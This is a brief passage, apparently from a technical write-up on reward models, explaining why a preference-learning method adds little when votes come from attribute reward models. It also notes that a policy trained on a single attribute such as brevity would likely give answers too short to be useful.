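The method is less useful when the votes come from attributes. The attribute reward models already match the attributes' vote shares exactly, so there is nothing left to learn. Training a separate policy on each reward model would also give poor results, because a single attribute doesn't balance several qualities the way people's overall preferences usually do. For example, a policy trained only on brevity would probably learn to write answers too short to be useful.
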